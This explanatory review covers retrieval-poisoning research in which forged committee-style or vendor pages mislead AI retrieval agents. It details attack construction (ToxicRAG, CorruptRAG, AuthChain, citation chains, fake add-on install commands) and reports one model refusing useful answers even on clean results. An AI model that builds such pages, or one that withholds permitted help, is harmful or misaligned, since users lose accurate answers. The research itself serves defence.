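# Web pages forged as institutional records to mislead AI retrieval agents

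## Retrieval agents, planted pages and the language of institutional records

A retrieval agent is a language model that searches for documents, reads them, and uses them to answer a question or take an action. Examples include chatbots with web search, coding assistants that look up documentation, and office assistants that search a company's mail. The underlying technique, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), adds the retrieved documents to the model's input, so the answer can draw on facts newer or more specialised than the training data. It also gives anyone who can add a document to the collection some influence over the answer. A planted page is a page, or text added to a page, that an attacker publishes for retrieval agents to read. A forged record is a planted page written in the style of an institution's working papers, about a review, decision or change that did not happen as described.

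### From query to answer

Chang, Bao and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, break the agent's work into query, retrieval and action. An embedding model turns the user's question into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts of similar meaning get similar numbers. Each document in the collection has a vector too. For a question $Q$ and a document $T$, the retriever computes

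$$S(Q,T) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and documents, and Sim is usually the cosine similarity or the dot product of the two vectors. The $k$ documents with the highest scores go to the model, and experiments commonly set $k$ at five. The model reads them together with the question and writes an answer or, in an agent, calls a tool. The score measures closeness of subject. Truth does not enter into it, and neither does the standing of the publisher.

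On the open web, a search engine does most of the ranking. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built a pipeline that relied on one for *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They rephrased each question as a pair of opposing statements, searched Google for both, and took the top 20 results for each. They then reduced every page to plain text and kept the 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a row that best matched the question. They left out the web address, publication date and page headings. A model in such a pipeline has only the passage itself as evidence of where it came from. An agent that keeps the address can also use that as evidence.

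### PoisonedRAG and the two conditions

Retrieval poisoning changes a system's answers by adding false documents to those it can retrieve, without altering the model. Researchers had earlier built strings of random characters that retrievers would return for almost any question, but such gibberish cannot give a model the attacker's chosen answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) defines two conditions that a planted text must meet. It must rank among the top $k$ results for the target question (the retrieval condition) and, once in the model's input, lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

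Their attack gives each condition its own part of the text. One part is a false passage of about thirty words, which a second language model writes and revises until it produces the wanted answer when it is the only context. The other part pulls the whole text towards the question in vector space. Where the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, a copy of the question does the job. Zou and colleagues planted five such texts for each of 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of search queries, in a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia texts. Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers. They also ran each part on its own, along with a planted instruction for comparison:

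| Planted text | Share of planted texts retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the question only | 100% | 3% |
| False passage only | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts together | 96% | 97% |
| Instruction to give the wanted answer | 73% | 62% |

The 97% comes from a test that favoured the attack. With five planted texts and five places in the input, the model hardly ever saw a true document. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PoisonedRAG with one planted text per question and found that it succeeded on 30% to 46% of Natural Questions items, though with smaller models and a far smaller collection.

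Competition from true pages matters even more. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack with GPT-4o-mini and measured 62% success. When they added more texts containing the correct answer to the collection, success fell to 11%, and a larger addition reduced it to 3%. At the 11% stage, the retriever still returned about half the planted texts. The share was similar for the false passage alone in the table above, but success there was 69%. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a false page does well when the other retrieved pages don't cover the point.

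None of this concerns institutional style. The false passages were short flat assertions, and Zou and colleagues asked for no particular genre.

### Two neighbouring practices

Prompt injection places instructions in text that a model reads, while a poisoned page contains false claims that the model may accept. Lu and colleagues make the same distinction between injected instructions and declarative misinformation. Injection can do more damage because the instructions can call for any action the agent is able to take. Chang and colleagues got GPT-4o to leak login keys in over 80% of trials with one malicious email, and they cite EchoLeak, a real case in which a malicious email was used to extract sensitive data.

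However, retrieval is an obstacle to injection. Across 11 standard document collections, Chang and colleagues found that ordinary malicious text never surfaced for natural questions until they added a short optimised prefix. A false statement about travel expenses has much more in common with a question about travel expenses than an instruction to run a script does, which is probably why the false passages in Zou and colleagues' experiment reached the model about half the time without any added text to aid retrieval.

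Once retrieved, a planted instruction may well be more effective than a false statement. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, planted instructions succeeded on 94% of Natural Questions items, compared with 62% for PoisonedRAG's false statements, the reverse of the earlier ranking. The false statement's advantage for the attacker is that it is harder to notice.

Search optimisation aimed at AI systems, often called generative engine optimisation, uses some of the same methods as retrieval poisoning for a different purpose. Wan and colleagues describe work of this kind that tries to maximise how much of a page's text appears in a long generated answer. A firm that rewrites its product page to match customers' questions is trying to meet the retrieval condition, and it can do so without making false claims. Retrieval poisoning uses false content to produce a particular wrong answer. The distinction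 is not always clear, since a page can be accurate in every sentence and still exist only to crowd out a competitor.

### Process language

Process language is the wording institutions use to record who reviewed, decided, approved or implemented what, and when. It appears throughout committee notes, vendor summaries and procurement memos.

| Document | What it normally records | Marks of authority | What an outsider can check |
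|---|---|---|---|
| Committee notes | Who met, what they discussed, what they decided, who must act on it | Name of the committee, meeting date, minute number, recorded decision, action with a deadline | That the committee exists; where it publishes its minutes, the date, number and decision too |
| Vendor summary | A supplier's product, price, certificates and standing with the buyer, condensed from a longer assessment | Assessing team, assessment date, contract or certificate number, approval status, date of next review | Company registration, and certificates whose issuer keeps a public list; rarely the buyer's assessment or approval |
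| Procurement memo | The need, the offers compared, the supplier chosen and why, who signed off | Buying department, date, tender number, award, next step such as contract signature | For large public contracts, usually the tender and award notices; for a private purchase, almost nothing |

A forger can copy most of the checkable details from the real institution. The page can name a real committee, give a date when it normally meets, and number the minute in the usual format. The decision is false, but unless the institution publishes its papers, that is the detail an outsider is least able to verify. A reference number implies that a register exists, but if the register is internal, no outsider can check the entry. A stated next step makes the page look like one paper in a sequence, and a reader who finds no trace of the follow-up can attribute that to delay.

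An outsider could not confirm most genuine internal memos any more than forged ones, so a lack of confirmation is poor evidence of forgery.

### Why a forged record might work

The hypothesis that this style helps an attacker depends on a four-step argument. The most closely related experiments and incidents test only parts of it.

A forged record reports a decision instead of arguing for a claim, so a reader is left to ask only whether the decision happened, not how it compares with opposing arguments. Some experiments on source labels offer some support for this. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed on one fact about an invented person, building or organisation, and varied the source named above each table. Every model tended to favour a table with a named source over one without. When both tables had sources,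 11 of the 13 models ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media accounts. The agencies were also fictional, so an official-sounding name was enough to produce this preference.

Tone may add to this, because minutes are written without hedging. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), an experiment on one model, replacing hedged wording with assertive wording in a false note added 16 percentage points of error, or 27 when the note also included a rationale. Crediting the note to a session organiser or a professor instead of a fellow participant added about 10 points, or about 25 with a rationale.

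Wan and colleagues have the best evidence against the idea that a sober tone is enough to make models accept a false claim. They gave models two web passages with opposite answers to a contentious question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and edited one of them. Adding scientific references or rewriting the passage in an objective or technical tone either had no effect on how often the models sided with it or made them do so less often. Making the passage more obviously relevant to the question helped a great deal. The models were of the GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 generation, now long superseded, and the edits changed the tone of an argument without turning it into a record of a decision, but anyone who holds this idea still has to explain the result.

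Citing a more prestigious source can also push a model away from a claim. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) found that all four models tested moved towards plainly false claims when these were attributed to more prestigious sources, up to the World Health Organization. When the claims were worded in absolute terms, however, the models moved further away from them as the source grew more prestigious. If that carries over to retrieval, a forger would do better to fake a modest administrative decision than a sweeping one.

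A forged record explains why it contradicts older pages. A bare false statement conflicts with whatever else the agent has retrieved, but a record of a change implies that the older pages were right when written and that somebody later decided otherwise. CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), does this by marking the correct answer as outdated, and ToxicRAG adds invented events and purported authorities to explain the change.

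Zhang and colleagues' benchmark gives some idea of how much it helps an attack to present the correct answer as outdated. After their first addition of correct texts to five question sets, PoisonedRAG succeeded on between 11% and 35% of questions, while the version of CorruptRAG in which a language model writes the planted text succeeded on between 47% and 66%. On Natural Questions, planted text made up a slightly smaller share of the retrieved set for CorruptRAG than for PoisonedRAG. Zhang and colleagues attribute CorruptRAG's higher success to the effort that goes into each planted text. Presenting the correct answer as outdated is a large part of that effort, but the two attacks also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate its effect.

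Internal decisions also make useful subjects for forged records because few are documented publicly. Thousands of pages state the capital of France, but perhaps none records whether a hospital's purchasing group dropped a supplier in March. The fall from 62% to 3% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows how much correct pages can weaken a planted one, and an attacker can avoid this problem by choosing a subject no other page covers. Schuster and colleagues found that showing the same social media table twice was enough to overturn the models' preference for the government source, even though the repeat added no new source. A single forged record on a well-covered subject would therefore be at a disadvantage however official it looked, while on an obscure subject an attacker could publish the record twice.

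The last step concerns detection. A filter that looks for commands addressed to the model will miss a forged record, because the record contains no instruction. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work that detected injected instructions with a very high hit rate and few false alarms, but that success does not transfer to a page that only reports a meeting that never took place. This step is the firmest of the four because it follows from what such a filter looks for, but it holds for any false statement in any style. It therefore gives an attacker a reason to prefer poisoning to injection, but not to prefer minutes to a blog post.

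The specific claim about style therefore rests on inference. Broad searches of the research literature found no study that isolates the effect of style, although a narrower search might find one. A simple experiment could test the claim by presenting one false statement as minutes, as a memo and as plain text, keeping the named body, date and length the same, and measuring retrieval and adoption separately.

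Existing work stops short of this. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) lists institutional labels, metadata and the framing of a rationale among the cues that earlier studies found to sway models between conflicting sources, but a label is a name attached to a text, not a way of writing it. *ConflictBank* (2024), a collection of over seven million claims paired with evidence, varies style only among encyclopedia, book and news. *Formality is Favored* (2024) does test style, with texts such as novels and newspaper reports, but it measures what models learn when they train on conflicting facts, not what they accept in a retrieved page. Schuster and colleagues put their facts in tables to keep style out, and left the interaction between style and source credibility to future work.

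## False updates attributed to committees and registries

ToxicRAG is the published attack closest to a forged record. Lu and colleagues plant a single page for each question. The page describes the old answer as once accepted, recounts invented events that overturned it, and attributes the new answer to bodies such as committees, registries and review boards. It reads as an explanatory paragraph, with no date, minute number or next step, so it relies more on the authority of institutions than on the wording of their working papers.

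### How ToxicRAG builds a page

Lu and colleagues illustrate the method with the question of who played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film of *Sense and Sensibility*. The correct answer is Greg Wise, but the attacker wants the system to answer Hugh Grant, who is also in the film.

A language model writes the page in stages. It first answers the question itself, and the page will present this answer as the "previously accepted" fact. If the attacker has no wrong answer in mind, the model proposes one. It then invents a short chain of events leading from the old answer to the new one. On the Willoughby page, newly catalogued studio contracts expose a labelling error in the casting archives. In a separate step, the model lists institutions that supposedly endorse the new answer. It then combines the events and the institutions into one paragraph of at most 220 words. The Willoughby page names the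 British Film Institute, the Jane Austen Society of North America and three other bodies.

Next, the model answers the question with only the new page as context. If the reply does not contain "Hugh Grant", the model revises the page, up to twice by default. A first draft might mention Grant but still leave Wise as the answer. This check covers only the generation condition.

Unlike an endorsement from a literary society, a studio contract could settle who played a part, so a careful human reader would give the invented events and the list of institutions different weight. It is much less clear which of them affects a model's answer.

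### Two earlier attacks with some of the same parts

CorruptRAG, an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, uses a false update but does not attribute it to an institution. The template version repeats the question, states that many texts still give the old answer and are out of date, and claims that the latest data support the new one. In the second version, a language model rewrites this as about thirty words of connected prose and checks that the result still produces the wrong answer. Neither version explains what changed or who decided it.

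In the original tests, with one planted text per question, the two versions of the attack succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions across four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4-turbo. PoisonedRAG, which only asserts the wrong answer, succeeded on 52% to 83% under the same limit. The attack still worked when the researchers deleted any one of four key words, including "outdated" and "latest".

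AuthChain, an attack from *One Shot Dominance* (2025), cites institutions but does not claim that a fact has changed. It extracts the people, places and relations mentioned in the question and writes a passage that covers all of them, so that one page appears to answer a question that would normally need several. It then writes a second passage, with a recent date, in which a suitable institution endorses the answer, and joins the two passages into one document.

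### What the comparison found

Lu and colleagues ran all of these attacks against four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen. They took 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several pages) and MS-MARCO (questions typed into a search engine). Each attack planted one page per question, and the retriever passed five pages to the model. Another language model judged whether the answer had adopted the false claim. Three researchers checked its verdicts on 300 answers and mostly agreed.

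| Attack | Treatment of the old answer | Credited to | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | None required | Nobody | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, template | Called outdated | Unnamed "latest data" | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | Called outdated | Unnamed "latest data" | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | None required | An institution | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
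| ToxicRAG | Overturned by invented events | Several institutions | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

The ranges cover the four models. On each model, ToxicRAG scored between 0 and 11 percentage points above the best of the other attacks.

The two CorruptRAG rows are the closest this experiment comes to testing style. Both versions make the same claim and neither names an authority, yet rewriting the template as ordinary prose added 12 to 31 points. Part of that gain may come from the check that the rewritten version has to pass. The two versions did about equally well in the original tests on OpenAI models, so awkward wording may reduce success mainly with small models. Because a blog post can be as fluent as a committee paper, this comparison of stilted and fluent text doesn't show whether an institutional style helps.

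CorruptRAG succeeded 28% to 77% of the time here, far below the 84% to 98% in its original tests. The cause is unclear because the models, retriever and document collections all changed. The drop does mean that ToxicRAG's lead over CorruptRAG applies only to small models. On the OpenAI models, calling the old answer outdated already succeeded so often that a more detailed story could have added little.

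### Small indexes and noisy margins

The Natural Questions and HotpotQA results come from tiny collections. Lu and colleagues indexed only the true passages that the benchmarks link to their chosen questions, 115 to 127 for Natural Questions and 200 for HotpotQA, and then added 100 planted pages, one per question. Nearly half of the Natural Questions index was therefore false, as was 47% of what the retriever returned for ToxicRAG. That is more than two planted pages in every five results, although the attacker had written only one for each question. The others gave false answers to unrelated questions.

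There were also only about 1.2 true passages per question, on average, to contradict the false page. These conditions favour the attack, since extra correct pages sharply reduced PoisonedRAG's success in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. In a further run on HotpotQA, Lu and colleagues enlarged the collection to as many as 100,000 passages and found that ToxicRAG's success was steadier than the CorruptRAG template's. But they drew the extra passages at random, so few would have dealt with the subject of the question.

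MS-MARCO was a harder test, with 9,139 true passages in the index and planted pages making up about 1% of it. It also produced the lowest success rates and the smallest lead, between 0 and 4 points.

The leads are uncertain. Lu and colleagues ran each attack once, did not guarantee that every attack was tested on the same questions, and claim no statistical significance. In the main comparison, ToxicRAG succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions items with Llama 3 8B, but in a later test of four retrievers it succeeded on 71% with nominally the same model, retriever and settings. Its success rate also fell from 80% to 70% on HotpotQA and from 62% to 56% on MS-MARCO. Differences of 6 to 17 points between runs of one attack make a lead of 0 to 11 points over another hard to interpret. Across all four retrievers, success ranged from 54% to 79%.

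The instructions told each model to answer from the supplied pages, or to admit that it didn't know if the pages held no answer. A model can follow that instruction without treating the page as reliable, and an agent told to compare sources might respond quite differently. In one printed example, the planted page says that the World Health Organization and four other bodies have confirmed that a wrist sprain gives people the ability to fly, and the model repeats the claim. In another, the model attributes its false answer to "the revised narrative". Lu and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so they don't show how often a model will accept an absurd claim.

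Lu and colleagues tested no defences and no models larger than 8 billion parameters. Newer commercial models still adopt planted answers. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average success rates on HotpotQA, across seven defences, of 62% against GPT-5.4-mini and 55% against Claude Haiku 4.5. That attack planted ten documents per question and did not rely on official endorsements, so whether a single page in ToxicRAG's style would work on these models is untested.

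The benchmarks may also be too simple. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that Natural Questions and HotpotQA barely resemble the long, dense documents found in working systems, and criticizes attacks that require the user's exact question. ToxicRAG requires the question to build the page. A forger targeting a hospital's purchasing decisions could probably guess the subject of the question, but not its wording.

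### Do the named authorities do any work?

Lu and colleagues did not test ToxicRAG without its institutions, or with the institutions but no invented events. They varied only the number of institutions they asked the writing model for, from 5 to 25, and the attack's success hardly changed. This could mean that five names already had the full effect or that the names had no effect.

Comparing attacks offers a little more information, though the comparison can be read in two ways. On MS-MARCO the rewritten CorruptRAG, which names nobody, came within 4 points of ToxicRAG on every model. This suggests that the institutions add almost nothing. But the retriever returned planted pages less often for ToxicRAG, on 66% of questions against 83%. Dividing success by retrieval gives a rough idea of how each attack fares once its page reaches the model:

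- PoisonedRAG: 39–49%
- CorruptRAG, rewritten: 70–75%
- AuthChain: 69–79%
- ToxicRAG: 92–95%

By this estimate, ToxicRAG's pages are much more likely to mislead a model once retrieved, and their weakness is in getting retrieved at all. The retrieval figures count any planted page, including one written for another question, but the retriever rarely returned more than one planted page on MS-MARCO, so this should distort the figures only slightly. Differences between the question samples are a bigger concern.

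Even if the gap is real, the institutions may not be its cause. ToxicRAG's pages also contain invented events and can run to 220 words, against about thirty for the rewritten CorruptRAG in its original form. Lu and colleagues did not equalise length between attacks, and ToxicRAG did worse at some of the shorter lengths they tried. AuthChain, which names an institution but describes no change, scored about the same as the rewritten CorruptRAG, which describes a change but names no institution. If anything, this suggests that the gap comes from combining the two, or simply from having more supporting text.

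*One Shot Dominance* gets closer to an answer because it tests AuthChain's two passages separately. The figures below are averages over six models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3. The numbers in brackets are the share of planted texts that were retrieved.

| Planted text | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 60% (100%) | 45% (93%) | 56% (97%) |
| Evidence chain only | 73% (99%) | 57% (89%) | 62% (93%) |
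| Authority passage only | 77% (99%) | 58% (68%) | 55% (65%) |
| Both passages | 87% (98%) | 82% (91%) | 78% (94%) |

On MS-MARCO and Natural Questions, the retriever found the authority passage for only about two thirds of questions, well below the rate for the evidence chain. The authority passage still succeeded nearly as often, so it must have been more effective when the model read it. The scoring is crude, since any answer containing the target words counted as a success. For one model, the authority passage's success rate was slightly higher than its retrieval rate, so a few of the successes had nothing to do with the planted text.

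A second experiment tests the effect of adding the authority passage to a false document. The researchers took 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval and made false documents by replacing the correct answer in genuine ones. They then tested these with and without the passage, alongside a growing share of unaltered documents. The passage raised the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 18% to 56% when half the documents were unaltered, and from 2.5% to 46% when three quarters were. Without the passage, the attack succeeded more often on GPT-4 than on GPT-4o, but the passage raised its success rate by less, from 41% to 55% and from 17% to 43% in the same two conditions.

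These figures are the strongest evidence that attributing a falsehood to a named authority makes it more effective. They also qualify the earlier finding that true pages crowd out false ones. On GPT-4o, additional true documents almost eliminated the plain falsehood but lowered the endorsed version's score by only about 9 points.

The added passage names an institution, but it also gives a recent date, repeats the false answer and makes the document longer. The comparison document is also a weak baseline, because a genuine article with one answer swapped may still contain details that fit the original answer. A fairer control would add a passage of the same length, with the same date and the same repeated answer, but without attributing it to anyone. Without that control, the 38-point gain on GPT-4o is an upper estimate of what the institution's name contributed in that test.

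### Do models respond to official style?

Some of that gain probably comes from the repetition. Wan and colleagues found that relevance mattered far more than style, but also that adding a single sentence to make a passage's position obvious made models' answers agree with it more often. AuthChain's authority passage also states the answer clearly, so it should help somewhat even without the institution.

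The measure behind Wan and colleagues' result is the win rate. For a passage $p_{\text{yes}}$ that answers yes to a question $q$, it is

$$\mathrm{WR}(p_{\text{yes}},q)=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim P_{q,\text{no}}}\big[\mathbb{1}[f(p_{\text{yes}},p,q)=\text{yes}]\big]$$

where $P_{q,\text{no}}$ is the set of passages that answer no and $f$ is the model's reply after reading one passage from each side. A win rate of 0.7 means that the model sided with the passage in 70% of its pairings. Wan and colleagues ran every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour a position in the input. To separate the effect of an edit from the effect of merely changing the text, they compared each one with a control that added a polite closing line.

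The study also examined the unaltered web passages. Neither a standard readability score nor the number of different words was related to win rate. Similarity between passage and question was strongly related to win rate for every model except GPT-4. That exception matters because GPT-4 was the most capable model in the group and the closest to those now in use.

Wan and colleagues also had models rate how convincing passages were on a scale from 1 to 5, and found that the ratings had little connection with which passages' answers the models adopted. Asking a model is therefore an unreliable way to learn whether an official-looking page would mislead it, since it could rate the page as unconvincing and still adopt its answer.

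More recent work also gives little support to the idea that models favor formal or encyclopedic writing. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares sentences from 110 documents that only models picked out with sentences that only human readers picked out. When the researchers matched sentences for length and position, none of the 11 surface features differed significantly between the two groups after correction for multiple tests. Almost every feature had appeared to matter before matching, but the models' sentences were about 20 characters longer, and longer sentences contain more of nearly everything. This evidence is indirect, because picking out a sentence is different from believing it. The confounding by length is directly relevant to ToxicRAG, though, because an official account of a change is nearly always longer than a bare assertion.

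Schuster and colleagues found a preference for sources labeled as government agencies. Together with AuthChain, this makes it fairly likely that naming an institution helps a false page when the other pages have nothing similar. The evidence that institutional prose helps is much weaker.

If a model accepts a false endorsement, its answer may not include a warning. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), a model used evidence that supported the right answer only by coincidence and became more accurate, but its confidence did not properly reflect how unreliable the evidence was. This result may not apply to forged endorsements, which are unreliable in a different way.

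Lu and colleagues could have measured the effects of the story and the endorsements separately by testing four versions of each page: a bare claim, one with only the invented events, one with only the institutions, and one with both. These versions would still not test the effect of genre, because they would lack the numbered minutes, recorded decisions and follow-up actions of real working papers.

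An attacker may be able to alter a real record instead of imitating any of these. In the method Chen and colleagues describe, the attacker starts with a legitimate document, such as a medical guideline, and works the false claim into it while keeping its style. Using this method on real committee minutes would preserve their process language, whether or not that language affected the model.

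## Vendor pages and procurement files that steer a recommendation

Most of the attacks described so far targeted questions with one right answer, but someone asking which password manager to buy or which supplier to shortlist has no such answer to check against, and sellers have a motive to plant pages. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) study endorsement, their term for an agent turning planted material into its own recommendation. Their test framework, SearchGEO, runs mostly commercial models on real search results, so its tests are closer to a working retrieval agent than those of ToxicRAG, which used small collections.

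### How SearchGEO plants its pages

SearchGEO has 44 queries, 11 each in health, finance, law and consumer IT, on topics such as diabetes supplements, investment funds, tenants' rights and VPN services. For each query, the attacker wants the agent to recommend a particular product, service or strategy, usually one with an invented brand name.

Chen and colleagues first saved the real Google results for every query. When an agent searches, a proxy, which is a program sitting between the agent and the search engine, returns the saved list of up to ten results with planted pages in place of the top result or the top three. The agent's first search always gets this altered list. Later searches also get it if they resemble a saved query. Otherwise, they go to the live search engine and return only clean results.

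This design assumes that the attacker's pages already appear in the retrieval results, so the success rates overstate what the same pages would achieve on the open web. But the attacker controls no government, university or Wikipedia pages and may not impersonate a real institution, so every authority it cites is fictional.

GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages, using the real results as a guide to depth and tone. It kept the background facts accurate and falsified only the claim about the target. Human reviewers then removed repeated phrases and other signs that the pages had the same author.

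The manipulations fall into three layers. The machine layer exploits differences between what a person sees on a page and what software extracts from it. The trust-signal layer fakes reasons to believe a page, and the compound layer combines several such signals. Chen and colleagues tested five modes, including two versions of the hidden-text mode, for a total of six attack conditions. The percentages below are success rates across the 13 models.

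| Layer | Mode | What the attacker does | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Hidden text, as instructions | Puts commands to the agent in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Machine | Hidden text, as evidence | Puts false findings in the same places | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Machine | Snippet mismatch | Makes the claim in the search summary but not on the page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
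| Trust signal | Forged authority | Publishes one page with invented credentials | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Trust signal | Synthetic consensus | Publishes three apparently unrelated pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Compound | Citation chain | Publishes an authoritative page, a review citing it and a forum thread citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The forged-authority page has a plausible address and title, made-up expert credentials and academic formatting. In the health example, it is a systematic review on the site of a journal that doesn't exist. For other queries it could be an expert's forum thread or a practitioner's article, so the 14.2% figure covers more than forged institutional pages. The synthetic consensus might be an institutional brief, a news article and a forum discussion, none of which mentions the others.

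### Which models fell for it

Each model ran every query once without an attack and once under each of the six attack conditions, for 308 cases, 264 of them attacks. No model endorsed the attacker's target in the clean runs. Under attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still never endorsed it, GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4%, the highest rate. The average was 13.4%.

The two versions of hidden text test whether false evidence gets past a model that resists commands. On Gemini 3 Flash, text hidden in the same places succeeded 2.3% of the time when it contained instructions and 18.2% of the time when it contained false findings. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, planted instructions did better than false statements. Newer models have probably had more training in refusing embedded commands. The gap is large only on Gemini 3 Flash, though, because most of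 the other models ignored both versions.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted pages on Gemini 3 Flash. Repeating the same forged-authority page two or three times made almost no difference. Adding distinct pages to the synthetic consensus raised the success rate from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Placing the three pages at the top, middle or bottom of the list made no significant difference. Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, found that repeating one table was enough to overturn a preference for an official source. The tasks are very different, but the newer result suggests that a forger may gain little by publishing the same minutes twice.

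On 11 of the 13 models, the citation chain, in which planted pages cite one another, did at least as well as the synthetic consensus, even though every citation led back to the attacker. Chen and colleagues infer that most models endorse an unfamiliar brand only when an authority backs the claim. That may be right, but the consensus pages could include an institutional source too, so the citations themselves may account for the difference. A set of forged minutes, a memo citing them and a vendor summary citing both would have the same structure, though SearchGEO didn't test one.

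The success rate of forged authority also varied by subject. It was 2.1% in finance cases, 7.0% in health cases, and 23.8% each in legal and consumer IT cases. Chen and colleagues deliberately worded the legal queries as how-to questions, which leave room for the agent to suggest a service.

A failed attack could still affect the answer. For example, an agent might list the invented brand as an option without recommending it. A judge model scored how far each answer had moved from a reference answer towards the attacker's aim, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 15% of the failed citation-chain attacks, the score was at least 0.3 higher than in the clean run.

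GPT-5.4-mini wrote the pages, judged the answers and was one of the models tested, which is a weakness in the design. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with all of its verdicts in a sample of cases where GPT-5.4-mini was the model tested. The check on authorship is weaker, because Claude rewrote only a sample of the planted pages, and Chen and colleagues tried them only on GPT-5.4-mini, which hardly ever fails. That provides little evidence about whether Gemini or DeepSeek would respond the same way to pages by a different writer.

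### The same seller, in different formats

SearchGEO never presents the same claim in several formats. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) come somewhat closer to testing style in *SafeGEO*. They built 600 shopping cases for products such as air purifiers and office chairs. In each test, they rewrote one page controlled by a seller whose product had a flaw relevant to the buyer, and kept the other pages truthful. As a control, they also rewrote the seller's page without deception.

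On three open models, the flawed product reached the top three in 3% to 13% of cases with the truthful rewrite and 78% to 91% with the deceptive rewrites. Rewriting alone therefore explains almost none of the effect. The pages were also closely matched for length.

Wen and colleagues distinguish authority laundering, in which a seller's page poses as independent, from evidence padding, which adds expert-sounding language or references that don't support the claim. On Gemma 4 31B, a fake independent buyer guide succeeded in 81% of cases, and so did a note padded with citations and an FAQ that buried the product's limitations. A checklist of false claims about the product succeeded in 75% of cases, and a selective comparison in 84%. Format seems to matter little once the page conceals the flaw, although the pages also differ in what they conceal and how.

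The high success rates are probably due in part to a lack of competing evidence. In each case the model received 22 documents covering about 20 products, so the seller's page would often have been the main source on its own product.

### Warnings and surrounding software

A model's vulnerability also depends on the software that runs it. Chen and colleagues tested three models in their basic agent, in the same agent with a defensive prompt, and in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with its own default instructions and tools. The defensive prompt set out a hierarchy of evidence and instructed the agent to check whether web domains were authentic and to require two or three independent sources for a claim.

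| Model | Attacks | Basic agent | Defensive prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | All | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Forged authority | 27.3% | 25.0% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | All | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Forged authority | 22.7% | 18.2% | 11.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | All | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Forged authority | 25.0% | 4.5% | 15.9% |

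The prompt helped every model overall, but it barely reduced the success of forged authority on Gemini 3 Flash, and the citation chain succeeded slightly more often with the prompt than without it. Three planted pages can appear to satisfy a requirement for independent sources, and an agent can't do much to authenticate a domain it has never seen.

OpenClaw more than doubled the success rate of forged authority on Gemini 3 Flash but roughly halved it on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Chen and colleagues didn't isolate the component responsible. They also had to tell the agents to search, because by default OpenClaw searched in only 29% of cases with Gemini 3 Flash and almost never with MiniMax M2.7. Without that instruction, both models would have looked safer than they were.

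In Wen and colleagues' tests, telling models to ignore instructions embedded in sources changed the attack's success rate by at most 3 points, which is expected because most of the deceptive pages contain no instructions. The most effective prompt made the model list each product's important claims and mark whether the sources supported or contradicted them. It reduced the success rate by 18 to 39 points, but the flawed product still reached the top three in at least 39% of cases.

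### When the recommendation is an install command

In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend an OpenClaw skill, an add-on that lets the assistant perform a task such as booking travel. A bad recommendation here is a command that installs the attacker's software. Three planted pages named the same skill, which didn't exist.

GPT-5.4-mini was one of the two most resistant models in the main test, but in this test it accepted the invented skill and gave the exact install command in all ten scenarios. GPT-5.5 did the same. Across three families of add-ons, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of 18 invented skills and GPT-5.5 accepted 16.

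Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none, but it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten scenarios when the search results were clean. In eight of them, it denied that OpenClaw or its skills were legitimate. When the researchers changed four tasks so that the skill would only read information, the model stopped denying this but still usually gave no useful answer.

Prior knowledge may explain GPT-5.4-mini's reversal. The model averaged only 1.36 searches per case in the main test, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the GPT models rely on prior knowledge. Its training data covers many established password managers, so an invented one has to compete with them, but it may contain nothing about a new catalogue of add-ons. The experiment didn't vary how familiar the products were, so this is a guess, but it fits the earlier evidence that planted pages work best when few other sources cover the subject.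 A hospital's choice of supplier is more like the add-on catalogue than the password managers.

### A real seller talking about its rival

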